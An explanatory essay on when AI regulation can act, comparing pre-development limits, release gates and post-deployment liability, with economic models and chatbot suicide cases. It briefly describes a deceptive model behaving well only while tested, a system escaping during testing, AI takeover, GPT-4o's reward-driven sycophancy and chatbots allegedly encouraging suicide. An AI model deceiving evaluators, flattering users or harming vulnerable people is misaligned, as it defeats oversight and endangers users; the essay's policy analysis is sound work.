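# Regulating AI after deployment or before development: which measures fit which threats

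## When in an AI system's life a rule can act

AI regulation consists of the laws, standards and official powers that governments use to try to limit the harm artificial intelligence does. These measures apply at different points in an AI system's life. Pre-development safeguards, such as training permits, limits on computing power and moratoria, apply before anyone trains the model. A release gate is a test, approval or staged rollout that a finished model has to pass before the company that built it offers it to outsiders. Post-deployment regulation applies once people are using the system and consists of liability, incident reporting, recalls and limits on particular uses.

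Lawmakers have regulated most technologies only after they came into use. Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023), in *The risks of risk-based AI regulation*, describe "Technology first, then regulation" as the received wisdom of Western policy, and count nuclear technology and human cloning among the rare exceptions. From the 1990s, lawmakers took the same approach to internet services. A provider became liable for illegal material on its service when it knew of the material, but was not liable for failing to foresee it. The European Union's AI Act, still a draft when Kretschmer and colleagues examined it, departed from this approach. The draft banned a few practices outright, including some forms of social scoring by public authorities, and required the makers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or law enforcement, to complete a conformity assessment before putting them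 on the market.

How late a rule can safely come depends on the threat model, which is an account of who or what would cause a harm, by which steps, how fast, and whether anyone could undo it. In 2024, Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch group that works to raise public awareness of threats to humanity's survival, argued that governments can regulate by trial and error if many AI systems enter society gradually and do harm through the positions people give them. Governments can then regulate after the technology is invented, at the point of use. On this view, a system that does an ordinary employee's work may need little regulation, but the same system in a chief executive's job may need a ban. In a takeover, however, a single very capable system gains power over humanity that people cannot take back, so governments would have to prevent it before anyone develops the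 system.

Barten is confident about gradual harms because slow introduction leaves time for feedback, but his critics reply that people may lose the means of correction in the meantime. His view of takeover matches that of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued that nobody can learn from an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Barten's claim leaves out the period between the decision to develop a model and its use by the public, when a company trains the model, uses it internally, tests it and decides whether to release it. Things can go wrong at any of those points.

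### From the decision to train to the harm

Before training a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, a developer chooses the data and the compute, which is the amount of calculation that will go into training. At this point, a government can require a permit, cap the compute or forbid the project, and the company's own board can decline to fund it. Nobody can test the model yet, because it does not exist. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, researchers from universities, think tanks and AI companies propose regulating models that could have dangerous abilities, since nobody can reliably predict which ones will (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023). They suggest using a very large amount of training compute as a first way to identify those models. This is a crude proxy because, as they concede, better data or better algorithms can also produce a leading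 model, so a threshold based on compute alone may miss some dangerous ones. They also mention assessing risks before training and avoiding large jumps in ability from one generation of models to the next. Smaller steps make the last model a better guide to the next.

A company starts to learn about a model during the training run, the computation that produces the model or adds to its abilities. The run can take months, and engineers can examine intermediate versions and stop if they dislike what they find. At first only the company knows what they found. A government can find out if the law requires developers to register large projects and report on them, or protects employees who speak up. Anderljung and colleagues propose both measures.

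A model can do work, and damage, before any customer sees it. Staff can use a working version to write code or run experiments while others are still testing it. A rule that applies only at release does not cover this internal use. *Why we should regulate AI before development*, an essay from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), draws attention to this period. A developer that finds its model too dangerous to release still has the model, and thieves may steal it or employees may leak it by mistake. The essay's example is Meta's LLaMA model, which leaked. Helpful measures include tight security around the weights (the learned parameters that make up the model), limits on who may use the model and for what, and records of what it does. Only the company can apply these measures day to day.

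The developer learns more from testing. Capability evaluations check whether the model can help with tasks such as carrying out a cyberattack or making a biological weapon. In red teaming, testers try to provoke the model into harmful behaviour. The developer can run these tests itself or bring in outside experts, and a regulator can require them where the law allows. Anderljung and colleagues propose using the results to decide whether to release the model without restriction, release it with safeguards, or not release it.

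*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) gives several reasons to expect that checks before deployment will miss some catastrophic risks. Testers cannot try every application of a general-purpose model. Some failures appear only when the model interacts with other systems or determined attackers, and others, such as the weakening of a critical industry after job losses, take time to develop. A deceptive model might also infer that it is being tested and behave well until the test ends. The Centre for Future Generations notes that users found ways round ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its public launch, despite extensive testing beforehand.

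The form of release determines how much control the developer keeps. If the company runs the model on its own servers and customers send it requests, the company can block particular users, limit the number of requests, remove or filter features, prohibit certain uses, or shut the model down. O'Brien and colleagues propose these five responses as a toolbox for incidents, but they state that such restrictions are largely unenforceable for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and alter.

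A model's risks can grow after deployment without any new training run, as users connect it to software tools, build agents that carry out long tasks on their own, and find better ways to prompt it. In an invented case from O'Brien and colleagues, a company raises the number of requests per hour that customers may make. Agents that used to stall after a few minutes become practical, and businesses adopt them widely. Journalists then discover that a political opposition is using them to destabilise the government of a small country. The company restores the old limit for everyone except pre-approved customers in critical services, such as emergency responders. It can do this quickly because the limit is a setting on its own machines. But customers who have built products on the model lose part of their service, and the more they depend on it, the harder the next restriction becomes.

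Public authorities also have the most information and the most options at this stage. They can see who uses the system and for what, so they can forbid one use and permit another. After a harm, courts can award damages and a regulator can order a recall. Kretschmer and colleagues want to rely mainly on liability, arguing that a firm that may have to answer for breaking the law will need to know what data went into its system and how to retrain it. Liability therefore affects earlier stages too, although courts apply it last. It has this effect only for harms after which there is still a claimant, a court and a solvent company.

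### The Collingridge dilemma

In his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the tension between knowledge and control. He reasoned that people can avoid a technology's harmful effects only if they know that it has or will have them and are able to change the technology. Early on, they can change it but know too little about its effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

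Collingridge used the example of the car, which Croy (1996) takes up in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 designers could easily have altered the car, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the problems with lead in petrol. Everybody knows about the pollution today, but change is hard because so much else depends on the car. The timing may be even more awkward with AI. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out that companies keep deploying AI in critical infrastructure, where people may recognise the bad consequences only after significant harm.

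Entrenchment is partly political. *Regulation of Emerging Risks* (2016), a law review article, describes how administrative law delays agencies by requiring them to have a good deal of information before they make a rule. Meanwhile the young industry consolidates, and by the time an agency can justify a rule, the industry has the political strength to defeat it. The article proposes a moratorium during which regulators organise experiments on the risk. This would keep the industry from consolidating while regulators learn, so it addresses both sides of the dilemma, provided the experiments can reveal what regulators need to know without the full technology in use.

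Collingridge put little faith in prediction. He wanted decisions that are easy to correct: people should be able to discover a mistake quickly and at little expense, the mistake should do little harm, and removing it should be fast. Genus and Stirling list the features that he thought made a technology hard to correct: long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. A frontier training run, with its purpose-built data centres, has several of these features. Genus and Stirling also report his conclusion that societies ought to avoid decisions they cannot take in small steps. That advice fits Barten's claim rather well, because it favours trial and error where mistakes are easy to correct and abstention where correction is impossible.

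Croy objects that keeping a technology easy to correct costs money, and anyone who cannot predict the harm at all cannot tell how much correctability is worth paying for. He also thinks total ignorance is rare. The consequences of the electric car in 1990 were far easier to forecast than those of the petrol car in 1908, because people had eight decades of experience with cars. For most technologies, predictions are reliable up to a point, and he thinks society should find out where that point is.

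The historical record is also more encouraging than the dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, another law review article, reviews some forty years of it and separates what people know about a risk from what they can do about it. Governments did clean up cars, though millions of dirty ones were already on the road when they began. The pollutants were measurable and the ways they did damage were mostly familiar, even when the engines were new. The article counts this as a success only if the environment can tolerate the delay without sudden collapse or irreversible change. It also finds cases where people knew very little about a risk but had unusually strong control over it. In the 1970s biologists paused the first experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, while experts assessed the danger. Public funders had leverage over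 the work, and the researchers were few and knew one another. No catastrophe followed, though the article acknowledges that this might have been luck. It is less optimistic about artificial intelligence, which it places among technologies so loosely defined that a rule aimed at "AI" may easily cover too much or too little.

### Five conditions for trial and error

Trial and error works when somebody notices a problem, finds its cause and makes a change that stops the harm. *Averting Catastrophe* (Morone and Woodhouse, 1988), a study of how the United States handled toxic chemicals, nuclear power and other hazards, describes four obstacles to this process in environmental policy: catastrophic errors, irreversible consequences, long delays before evidence emerges, and too many possible sources to watch. Together with Collingridge's idea of an easily corrected decision, these obstacles yield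 five conditions for judging each of the eight cases that follow.

Regulating an AI system after deployment can work only if the harm is survivable. A car with faulty brakes may kill its driver, an irreparable loss for the family, but the manufacturer, the safety agency and the other owners are still there to carry out a recall. Correcting the problem takes surviving people and institutions that still answer to them.

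Somebody must notice the harm. Sour milk is obvious at the first sip, but carbon monoxide from a broken boiler has no smell, and a family without an alarm may blame their headaches on a cold. Morone and Woodhouse report that persuasive evidence against the pesticide DDT took about 25 years to accumulate, and that evidence against lead and asbestos took longer, while the damage grew.

Noticing a harm is of limited use until someone has traced its cause. A person who gets a rash after changing only her soap knows what to stop using, but if she also changed her washing powder and diet that week, she has to guess. Regulators can face a far longer list of possible causes. More than sixty thousand chemicals were in commercial use in the United States when Morone and Woodhouse wrote.

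A correction must also take effect faster than the harm spreads. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) uses pandemics as an example. Border closures and lockdowns do the most good early, while information is incomplete, and may do little once the disease has spread beyond containment. The case for drastic action can therefore weaken as the evidence improves, and a regulator who waits for proof may act too late.

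The cause also has to be something that people can still change or withdraw. A developer can change or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can take back published weights once other people have copied them.

A harm that fails any one of these conditions can defeat trial and error, even if it meets the others. But most of the conditions depend partly on preparation. Keeping records makes a harm easier to trace, a staged rollout slows its spread, and a developer that has not released the weights can still withdraw the model. Measures taken before release can therefore make correction after release possible. Morone and Woodhouse found that American regulators took a similar approach to other hazards. The regulators set up protections to limit the damage from errors, sometimes assumed the worst where they were unsure, and tested for dangers where they could instead of waiting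 for accidents.

People can learn from experience how quickly they notice a fault or how long a recall takes, and do better the next time. But they have to predict whether a harm is survivable, because learning it from experience risks a harm that people do not survive. Barten's division of AI harms into those that can wait to be addressed and those that cannot is a prediction of this kind.

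## What decides whether to act before or after harm

The five conditions for trial and error concern whether people can still correct a harm. Economists who study law have mostly dealt with accidents that people can survive and compensate, and they ask whether rules that require precautions in advance work better than lawsuits that make the injurer pay afterwards. Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School made the classic comparison in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). He identified four factors that determine which works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

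### Shavell's four factors

A factory owner usually knows better than an inspector how dangerous a machine is and what a guard for it would cost. Making the owner pay for injuries gives him a reason to use that knowledge, whereas an inspector who knows less may demand a useless guard or overlook a necessary one. A public authority can know more than the owner when understanding a risk takes research that no single firm would pay for, such as decades of health records on a chemical. AI developers know their own models better than any ministry does, which favours holding them liable after harm, but they have no special knowledge of how a hospital or a power grid would cope if a model failed.

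Liability also depends on the injurer being able to pay and on victims going to court. Victims may not sue if the harm is spread thinly across many people, appears years later or has many possible causes. The families who have sued over chatbots know which product their relative was using, but a person turned down for a job may never find out that software made the decision.

Administrative cost favours liability in most industries, because courts act only after something goes wrong, while a regulator has to supervise every company, including the careful ones. The saving is smaller for frontier AI, because only a few companies train frontier models and inspecting them all would cost little compared with what they spend.

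In a working paper, Shavell (1983) concluded that liability should be the main control on the typical accidents of tort law (the law of compensation for wrongful harm), and that governments should directly constrain activities that pose major hazards to health or the environment. He thought neither method was enough alone, because regulators know too little about the risks, and injurers who may escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay have too little reason to be careful. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, he therefore found that using both is generally best. Rules set a minimum for firms that do not fear lawsuits, while liability leads other firms to take precautions that the regulator did not think of.

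### When the harm exceeds the firm's assets

Lawyers call a defendant "judgment proof" if it cannot pay all that it owes. In Shavell (1986), *The Judgment Proof Problem*, an injurer with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000, since he loses everything either way. An electricity company with $100 million in assets may likewise build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, because it can lose only its $100 million. It may also spend too little on the plant's safety.

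Let x be a firm's cost of taking care, p(x) the chance of an accident given that care, and L the loss if an accident happens. Society does best when the firm minimises x + p(x)L. A firm that has assets y smaller than L and cares only about its average result minimises x + p(x)y instead.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI company has assets of $1 billion and could cause an accident costing $100 billion. An $8 million precaution would cut the chance of the accident from 1% to 0.5%. It would save society $500 million on average but reduce the company's own expected bill by only $5 million, so the company is better off without it.

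That calculation assumes strict liability, under which a firm pays for any harm it causes. Under a negligence rule, a firm pays only if it took less than due care. If due care includes the $8 million precaution, the company will buy it because doing so removes its entire expected bill of $10 million. Shavell showed that a negligence rule can therefore keep firms careful even when their assets fall somewhat short of the harm. The rule fails when assets fall further short. With assets of $500 million, the company would save only $5 million by buying the precaution, so it would again refuse. Courts must also be able to determine what due care would have been, which is difficult when the engineers themselves disagree about it.

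Insurance could make up for missing assets, but firms with few assets have little reason to buy it. If the man with $30,000 insures himself for the full $100,000, seven-tenths of his premium pays for losses he would never have borne. Insurance makes people more careful only if the insurer can see what they do and price the policy accordingly. Otherwise it can make them less careful. Shavell's example is that an insurer might be unable to judge the training of a nuclear plant's operators. An insurer of AI companies could probably check who has access to a model's weights, but it would find it harder to tell how seriously the staff had investigated an odd test result.

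### Making companies pay for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, wants to close this gap without giving up liability. He came to AI from climate law (AXRP, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, 2024). Like a carbon tax, his proposal would make companies pay for risks they impose on others. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large for compensation to be feasible. He would charge companies for that risk before a catastrophe happens, by adding punitive damages when they cause smaller accidents that could have been far worse.

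Suppose an AI agent has a 1% chance of causing a $1 million accident and a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. (These numbers are invented too.) The catastrophe adds $1 million to the expected harm, but no court will collect damages for it afterwards. If the court can collect only in the 1% of cases where the small accident happens, it has to add $100 million in punitive damages to the $1 million in compensation to cover the catastrophe's expected harm. A company that expects such a judgment has a reason to count the catastrophe among its costs before it releases the agent.

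In his summary, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil explains that current American law generally requires victims to prove negligence and greatly restricts punitive damages. He would apply strict liability and loosen the restrictions, which would require courts or legislatures to act.

A company with $10 million cannot pay a judgment of $101 million, so Weil also wants compulsory insurance. Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), the announcement of a talk he gave in February, describes insurance requirements that rise with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities. If developers could not go ahead without a policy, liability would affect them before any harm occurred. They would first have to convince an insurer to cover them, much as they would have to convince a regulator to grant a permit. But an insurer can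 also run out of money, and for the largest risks Weil relies on punitive damages.

To set those damages, someone has to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. If the true chance in the example were one in a hundred thousand, the right award would be $1 billion, and a jury would have little basis for choosing between the two. The proposal also works only if there is a near miss first, because if the first serious failure is the catastrophe itself, there is no earlier case in which to collect damages.

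Liability could also give companies strong incentives to prevent small accidents without doing much about the risk of catastrophe, as Weil concedes in the discussion under *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. Such accidents can serve as warning shots, harmful but survivable events that reveal a larger danger in time to act on it. Weil would therefore set the highest damages for small harms that companies can prevent only by making the catastrophe less likely too. That is a sensible aim, but a court would have to know which precautions reduce which risks, and even the developers may not know this.

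Heavier liability may also discourage useful work. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) cites a study by Galasso and Luo, which found that patenting on medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability.

Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see tort law mainly as a "gap-filler" until governments regulate frontier AI directly. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) replies that liability deals with the core problem, which is that developers impose risks on other people. Shavell's factors support Weil for accidents that a company can pay for and a victim can trace, but support his critics for the largest harms. For those harms, Weil's scheme works only if courts can estimate the damages from a catastrophe using evidence from a much smaller accident.

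### The value of keeping options open

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied a choice between preserving a natural area and developing it, for instance by flooding a valley for a dam. Nobody yet knows how much the valley will be worth in its natural state. A planner can preserve the valley now and still build the dam later, but cannot get the valley back once it is flooded. Arrow and Fisher showed that the planner should count the loss of this choice against the dam. Waiting can therefore be right even if the dam looks slightly better on average and the planner is not averse to risk.

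The argument for waiting depends on people learning more in the meantime. If they will know no more about the valley in ten years than they do today, waiting only postpones the electricity. The argument also depends on one choice being harder to reverse than the other. A government that delays a medical AI system can release it next year, but the delay also does permanent harm if patients die in the meantime.

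Winter and Bullock apply similar thinking to AI that could transform society. In *Radical Optionality*, they argue that anyone who thinks such AI is possible should support radical efforts to keep society's options open, partly because technology often moves faster than the law. They do not try to prove that such AI will come. Their argument supports preparing for it but does not settle how quickly people should adopt AI in the meantime. Two economic models differ on that speed because they are built on different assumptions about how people learn.

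### Learning by waiting

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy of many sectors that can each switch from an old technology to a new one whose productivity grows faster. The new technology may also turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. A disaster would do more damage the more capable the technology had become, and some sectors that had adopted it could not switch back. For example, they suggest that secondary schools may be unable to withdraw chatbots even after it becomes clear that they harm learning.

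Nobody knows at first whether there will be a disaster, but each year without one makes it less likely that one is coming. A sector should adopt the technology when the extra output it would gain each year exceeds

μ × λ × η × K.

Here μ is the current probability that a disaster lies ahead, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive if one does lie ahead, and η is the chance that the sector could not switch back. K is the present value of everything the sector would lose if it could not switch back. As years pass without a disaster, μ falls, and sectors with larger potential damages can join.

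The best path is therefore to adopt the technology gradually, typically slowly at first and faster later. Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a 20% chance of disaster, double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts. They assume that a disaster, if there is one, arrives after 20 years on average, that half of the sectors using the technology cannot switch back, and that the damage in each of those sectors is between one and five times its output. If 20 years pass without a disaster, the probability of one falls from 20% to about 8%. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%.

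In this model, a technology that promises faster growth should spread more slowly if its potential damages exceed its benefits. Faster growth also means larger damage if the technology proves harmful, and when the future gains are very large, a few years' delay takes away only a small part of them. In sectors where damages are small, faster growth speeds up adoption.

Private firms adopt AI too early, since they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order. For example, AI-made disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media company. A tax set separately for each sector could correct both problems, but the government would need to know a great deal about each sector's risks. Acemoglu and Lensman also propose a simpler rule, under which sectors with low potential damage may use AI freely and the others must wait until a set date.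 This is close to Barten's idea of regulating AI at the point of use.

The model fits AI takeover less well. It covers when to use a technology that already exists, so it leaves out harm that a system does inside the company training it. Damage in the model is lost output, and the economy continues afterwards. Acemoglu and Lensman note that this may be the wrong way to treat existential risk, and they cite a model by the economist Charles Jones in which AI speeds up growth but has a small chance of causing human extinction. In Jones's model, how much risk is worth accepting depends heavily on how risk-averse people are and on whether the benefit they get from consuming more has a limit. If rich people gain almost nothing from becoming richer, extra growth cannot justify much risk to their lives.

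### Learning by use

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn about the danger at the same speed whether every sector uses the technology or none does. They reason that people can often recognise a possible misuse before a technology is widespread. Gans calls this "lab learning" and asks what happens if people can learn about harms only by using AI.

His model has two periods. In the first, a planner chooses how widely to adopt AI. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out equals the share of possible adoption, so full adoption is certain to reveal the harm. If adoption is reversible, the planner should either adopt AI fully at once or not adopt it at all, because a partial trial reveals less and postpones some of the benefit. Full adoption can be right even if the planner expects a loss in the first period, because it reveals whether AI is safe enough to keep.

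Irreversibility complicates the result. A planner who thinks AI is probably worth having may hold back a little to avoid being stuck with a harmful system everywhere, while one who thinks it probably is not worth having may still adopt some of it to learn more. If a laboratory can reveal the harm, nobody needs to adopt AI to learn about it, so irreversibility is a reason to wait. The version Gans published in 2025 keeps the main conclusion that learning by use generally favours faster adoption, especially if adoption is reversible.

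Whether it is more realistic to learn from laboratory tests or from actual use depends on the harm. Laboratory tests work well when the product behaves the same way outside the laboratory, as medicines and building materials do. They work less well when people change their behaviour in response to the product. Gans gives the example of a social media algorithm that seems harmless in a short trial but has wider effects once everyone uses it. He leaves out the concentration of economic and political power because he doubts that either kind of learning would help much with it.

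Gans also assumes that a planner who discovers harm can still respond, so his argument for speed applies only to harms that leave the planner able to respond.

### A worked example

A calculation using Gans's two periods and entirely invented numbers shows how much depends on this. An AI system yields a benefit of 10 in each period and has a 10% chance of being dangerous. The developer can release it at once, or test it in the first period and release it in the second if it passes.

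Suppose first that a dangerous system does damage of 50, and that one period of use reveals the danger, so the developer can withdraw the system. Releasing at once brings 10 in the first period, minus an average loss of 5 (a 10% chance of losing 50). There is a 90% chance that the system is safe and still in use in the second period, which adds an average of 9 and makes the total 14. Testing first gives up the first period and, if the test is perfect, brings only the 9, so releasing at once is better even though it sometimes does harm.

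Now suppose that the damage is 10,000 and irreversible. If the system is safe, releasing it at once brings a benefit of 20 over the two periods, which contributes 18 to the average. If it is dangerous, it brings a benefit of 10 and then does 10,000 in damage, which contributes −999, so the average is −981. With a perfect test, the average is still 9, because the test stops every dangerous system.

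| Choice | Danger costs 50; system can be withdrawn | Danger costs 10,000 and is final |
|---|---|---|
| Release at once | 14 | −981 |
| Perfect test, then release | 9 | 9 |
| Test that misses half the dangerous systems, then release | 7 | about −490 |
| Do not build | 0 | 0 |

A test that misses half the dangerous systems is tolerable in the first case but ruinous in the second. In the second case, it lets through a dangerous system 5% of the time, with a net loss of 9,990 each time. The expected loss is therefore about 500, compared with an expected gain of 9 from safe systems, so it is much better not to build the system. If m is the share of dangerous systems that the test misses, building is worthwhile only when 9 is greater than 0.1 × m × 9,990, which means that m must be below about 0.9%.

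This result depends on the size of the loss, not on irreversibility alone. If the damage were 50 in each period and nobody could withdraw the system, releasing at once would still be worth 10, slightly more than testing. A final catastrophe is a much larger loss because the whole future is lost too.

The result also depends on the assumed 10% chance of danger, which nobody can measure. Someone who puts that chance at 1% can accept a test that misses almost 10% of dangerous systems. If the chance is below about 0.2%, even releasing the system immediately without a test is better than not building it. People who agree on the rest of the calculation can therefore still disagree about whether to build, because they estimate the chance of danger differently.

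Two further assumptions in the table favour opposite sides. The first is that not building has a value of zero, which is too generous if a less careful company then builds the same system. The second is that testing is safe. Developers have to build a system before anyone can test it, so if it can escape or do damage during the test, the 0.9% allowance has to cover those failures as well.

Even if a test were this good, that would be hard to prove. To be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 0.9% of dangerous systems, testers would have to try it on about 330 systems known to be dangerous and catch every one. If the danger is a takeover, nobody could safely assemble such a collection. Testers could practise on weaker systems deliberately trained to misbehave, but they would need a reason to believe that a stronger system would be as easy to catch.

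## Chatbots and users at risk of suicide: correction after release

Millions of people were already using chatbots when families began to allege that the chatbots had encouraged their children to end their lives. The families sued, the companies changed their products, and legislators wrote rules for chatbots. Although people died before these corrections, this case comes closest of the eight to the conditions under which governments can regulate by trial and error.

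### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI is an app on which people create and talk to chatbots that imitate celebrities, fictional characters or invented companions. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old user in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024, according to ABA Journal's *Google and chatbot maker settle lawsuit*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI and Google that October. She alleged that her son felt he had fallen in love with one of the chatbots, and that Character.AI neither notified her nor offered help when he expressed suicidal thoughts, according to Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026).

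On 7 January 2026, before any jury heard the case, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle. The court dismissed the suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). The companies also settled with several other families. They did not disclose the amounts, and Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the filings.

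By the time Garcia sued, Character.AI had added a pop-up that directed users to a crisis line when they typed certain phrases about self-harm. It later added parental controls, and in November 2025 it barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its chatbots. The ban removes these conversations for minors instead of trying to make them safe, and it works only if the company can tell which users are minors.

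In October 2026 the company filed for bankruptcy. It hopes to keep the platform running through a court-supervised sale and will otherwise close it. Disney has agreed to pay $20 million to license some of the company's intellectual property. Vesti.bg's *Фалира стартъп за ИИ, оценяван на милиард долара*, a Bulgarian news report, lists the company's stated liabilities as between $50 million and $100 million. Families who sue now may have to compete with its other creditors, which is the weakness of liability that Shavell identified in firms with few assets.

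### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In the spring of 2025, OpenAI had to correct a different fault in ChatGPT. An update to GPT-4o, then the model behind much of ChatGPT, had made it sycophantic. It flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI explained how this happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

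OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers and adjusting the models to produce more answers like those that score well. For this update it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so the new score probably rewarded agreement. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main score that had limited flattery.

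OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, staff monitoring early use could see that the model was not behaving as they wanted. That night they changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI withdrew only the update. GPT-4o itself stayed in the consumer app until 13 February 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*.

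A company can evidently correct a hosted model within days if the fault appears in data it already monitors. A change of tone across millions of conversations is visible in that data, but one teenager's growing reliance on a chatbot over several months is much harder to see.

### Raine v. OpenAI and the changes to ChatGPT

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August in *Raine v. OpenAI*, alleging that ChatGPT had validated and encouraged his suicidal thoughts and helped him plan his death, according to their lawyers' statement, Tech Justice Law's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025). They brought claims for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability. They also argued that OpenAI could already block conversations and did so when users asked for copyrighted material, but chose not to when users talked about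 self-harm (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025)).

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a post about the safeguards it hoped to improve. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) describes the 120-day plan the company set out a week later. OpenAI would send conversations showing acute distress to models that applied its safety guidelines more consistently, strengthen protections for teenagers and let users name a trusted contact.

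The Raines are still waiting for a verdict. In January 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered that their suit be coordinated with a dozen others so that the courts could handle shared evidence and legal questions together (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026). By July there were about two dozen suits, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more. Swift (2026) wrote in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that the litigation could last for years.

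OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published on 27 October 2025, gave the first indication of how many of the company's users might be at risk. It estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week had conversations containing explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The Australian Psychological Society calculated that this came to about 1.2 million of ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users. The figure does not measure harm done by ChatGPT, since many of these people would have had such thoughts anyway and some may have found the conversation helpful. But with so many people at risk, even a rare failure in how the model replies could affect a large number of them each week.

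### California's Senate Bill 243

California's governor signed *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) on 13 October 2025, and most of its duties took effect on 1 January 2026, as the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims notes. The law covers "companion chatbots", defined as systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many interactions. It excludes bots used only for customer service or technical assistance. The definition depends on what a system can do, so it may well include a general assistant like ChatGPT.

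An operator may not let a companion chatbot talk to users unless the operator has a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the operator must publish the protocol's details. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must make clear that it is not one.

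If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also tell them that they are talking to an AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or encouraging them to engage in sexual conduct. But the statute does not require operators to check users' ages, so a child who claims to be an adult may receive none of these protections.

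Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees and damages of at least $1,000 per violation. Suing is easier than under ordinary negligence law because a plaintiff can point to a specific statutory duty. No official has to approve the chatbot or see test results before its release.

From 1 July 2027 operators must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. Legislators weakened this part of the bill. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, an earlier version included regular independent audits and yearly counts of how often a chatbot had itself brought up suicide. The final law replaced the audits with self-reporting, which led some supporters to withdraw their backing, and requires operators to count only how often they referred users to crisis services. That number will be of little use for judging whether chatbots have become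 safer, because it could rise if more users are in distress, detection improves or the company grows.

### China's rules on human-like AI services

China's rules, which five government agencies issued in April 2026, took effect on 15 July. They apply to services that imitate a person's character and way of communicating to offer continuing emotional interaction. They exclude services such as customer service and work assistants. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) sets out their main requirements.

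Providers must collect each user's age and the details of a guardian or emergency contact. If a user's life appears to be in danger, the provider must intervene and notify the guardian or emergency contact promptly. A draft from December 2025 had also required providers to hand such conversations to a human operator (Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*), but the agencies dropped this requirement from the final text.

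Contacting a user's family is more serious than showing a hotline number, and it depends on detecting the danger accurately. OpenAI estimated that 1,500 in every million users show explicit signs of suicidal planning. Suppose a detector finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else (both rates are invented). Per million users, it would correctly flag 1,350 people and wrongly flag almost 10,000. A provider could set a stricter threshold to reduce the false alarms, but it would then miss more people who need help.

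The rules for minors are stricter than California's. Providers may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives, need a guardian's consent to offer other human-like services to children under 14, and must take effective measures to identify underage users. Providers also may not excessively flatter users of any age or foster emotional dependence in them. After every two hours of continuous use, they must remind users to watch the time, according to City-Yuwa's Japanese translation of the full text, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026).

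Xin Yanyan (2026) compares Chinese and American rules in *价值嵌入与程序防御* and argues that the American states let people decide how close to get to a chatbot and step in only at extremes such as suicide, while China treats dependence itself as a risk. Acting on dependence could help people well before a crisis. But dependence is harder to define, because a regulator has to decide when comfort becomes unhealthy for an adult who says he values it.

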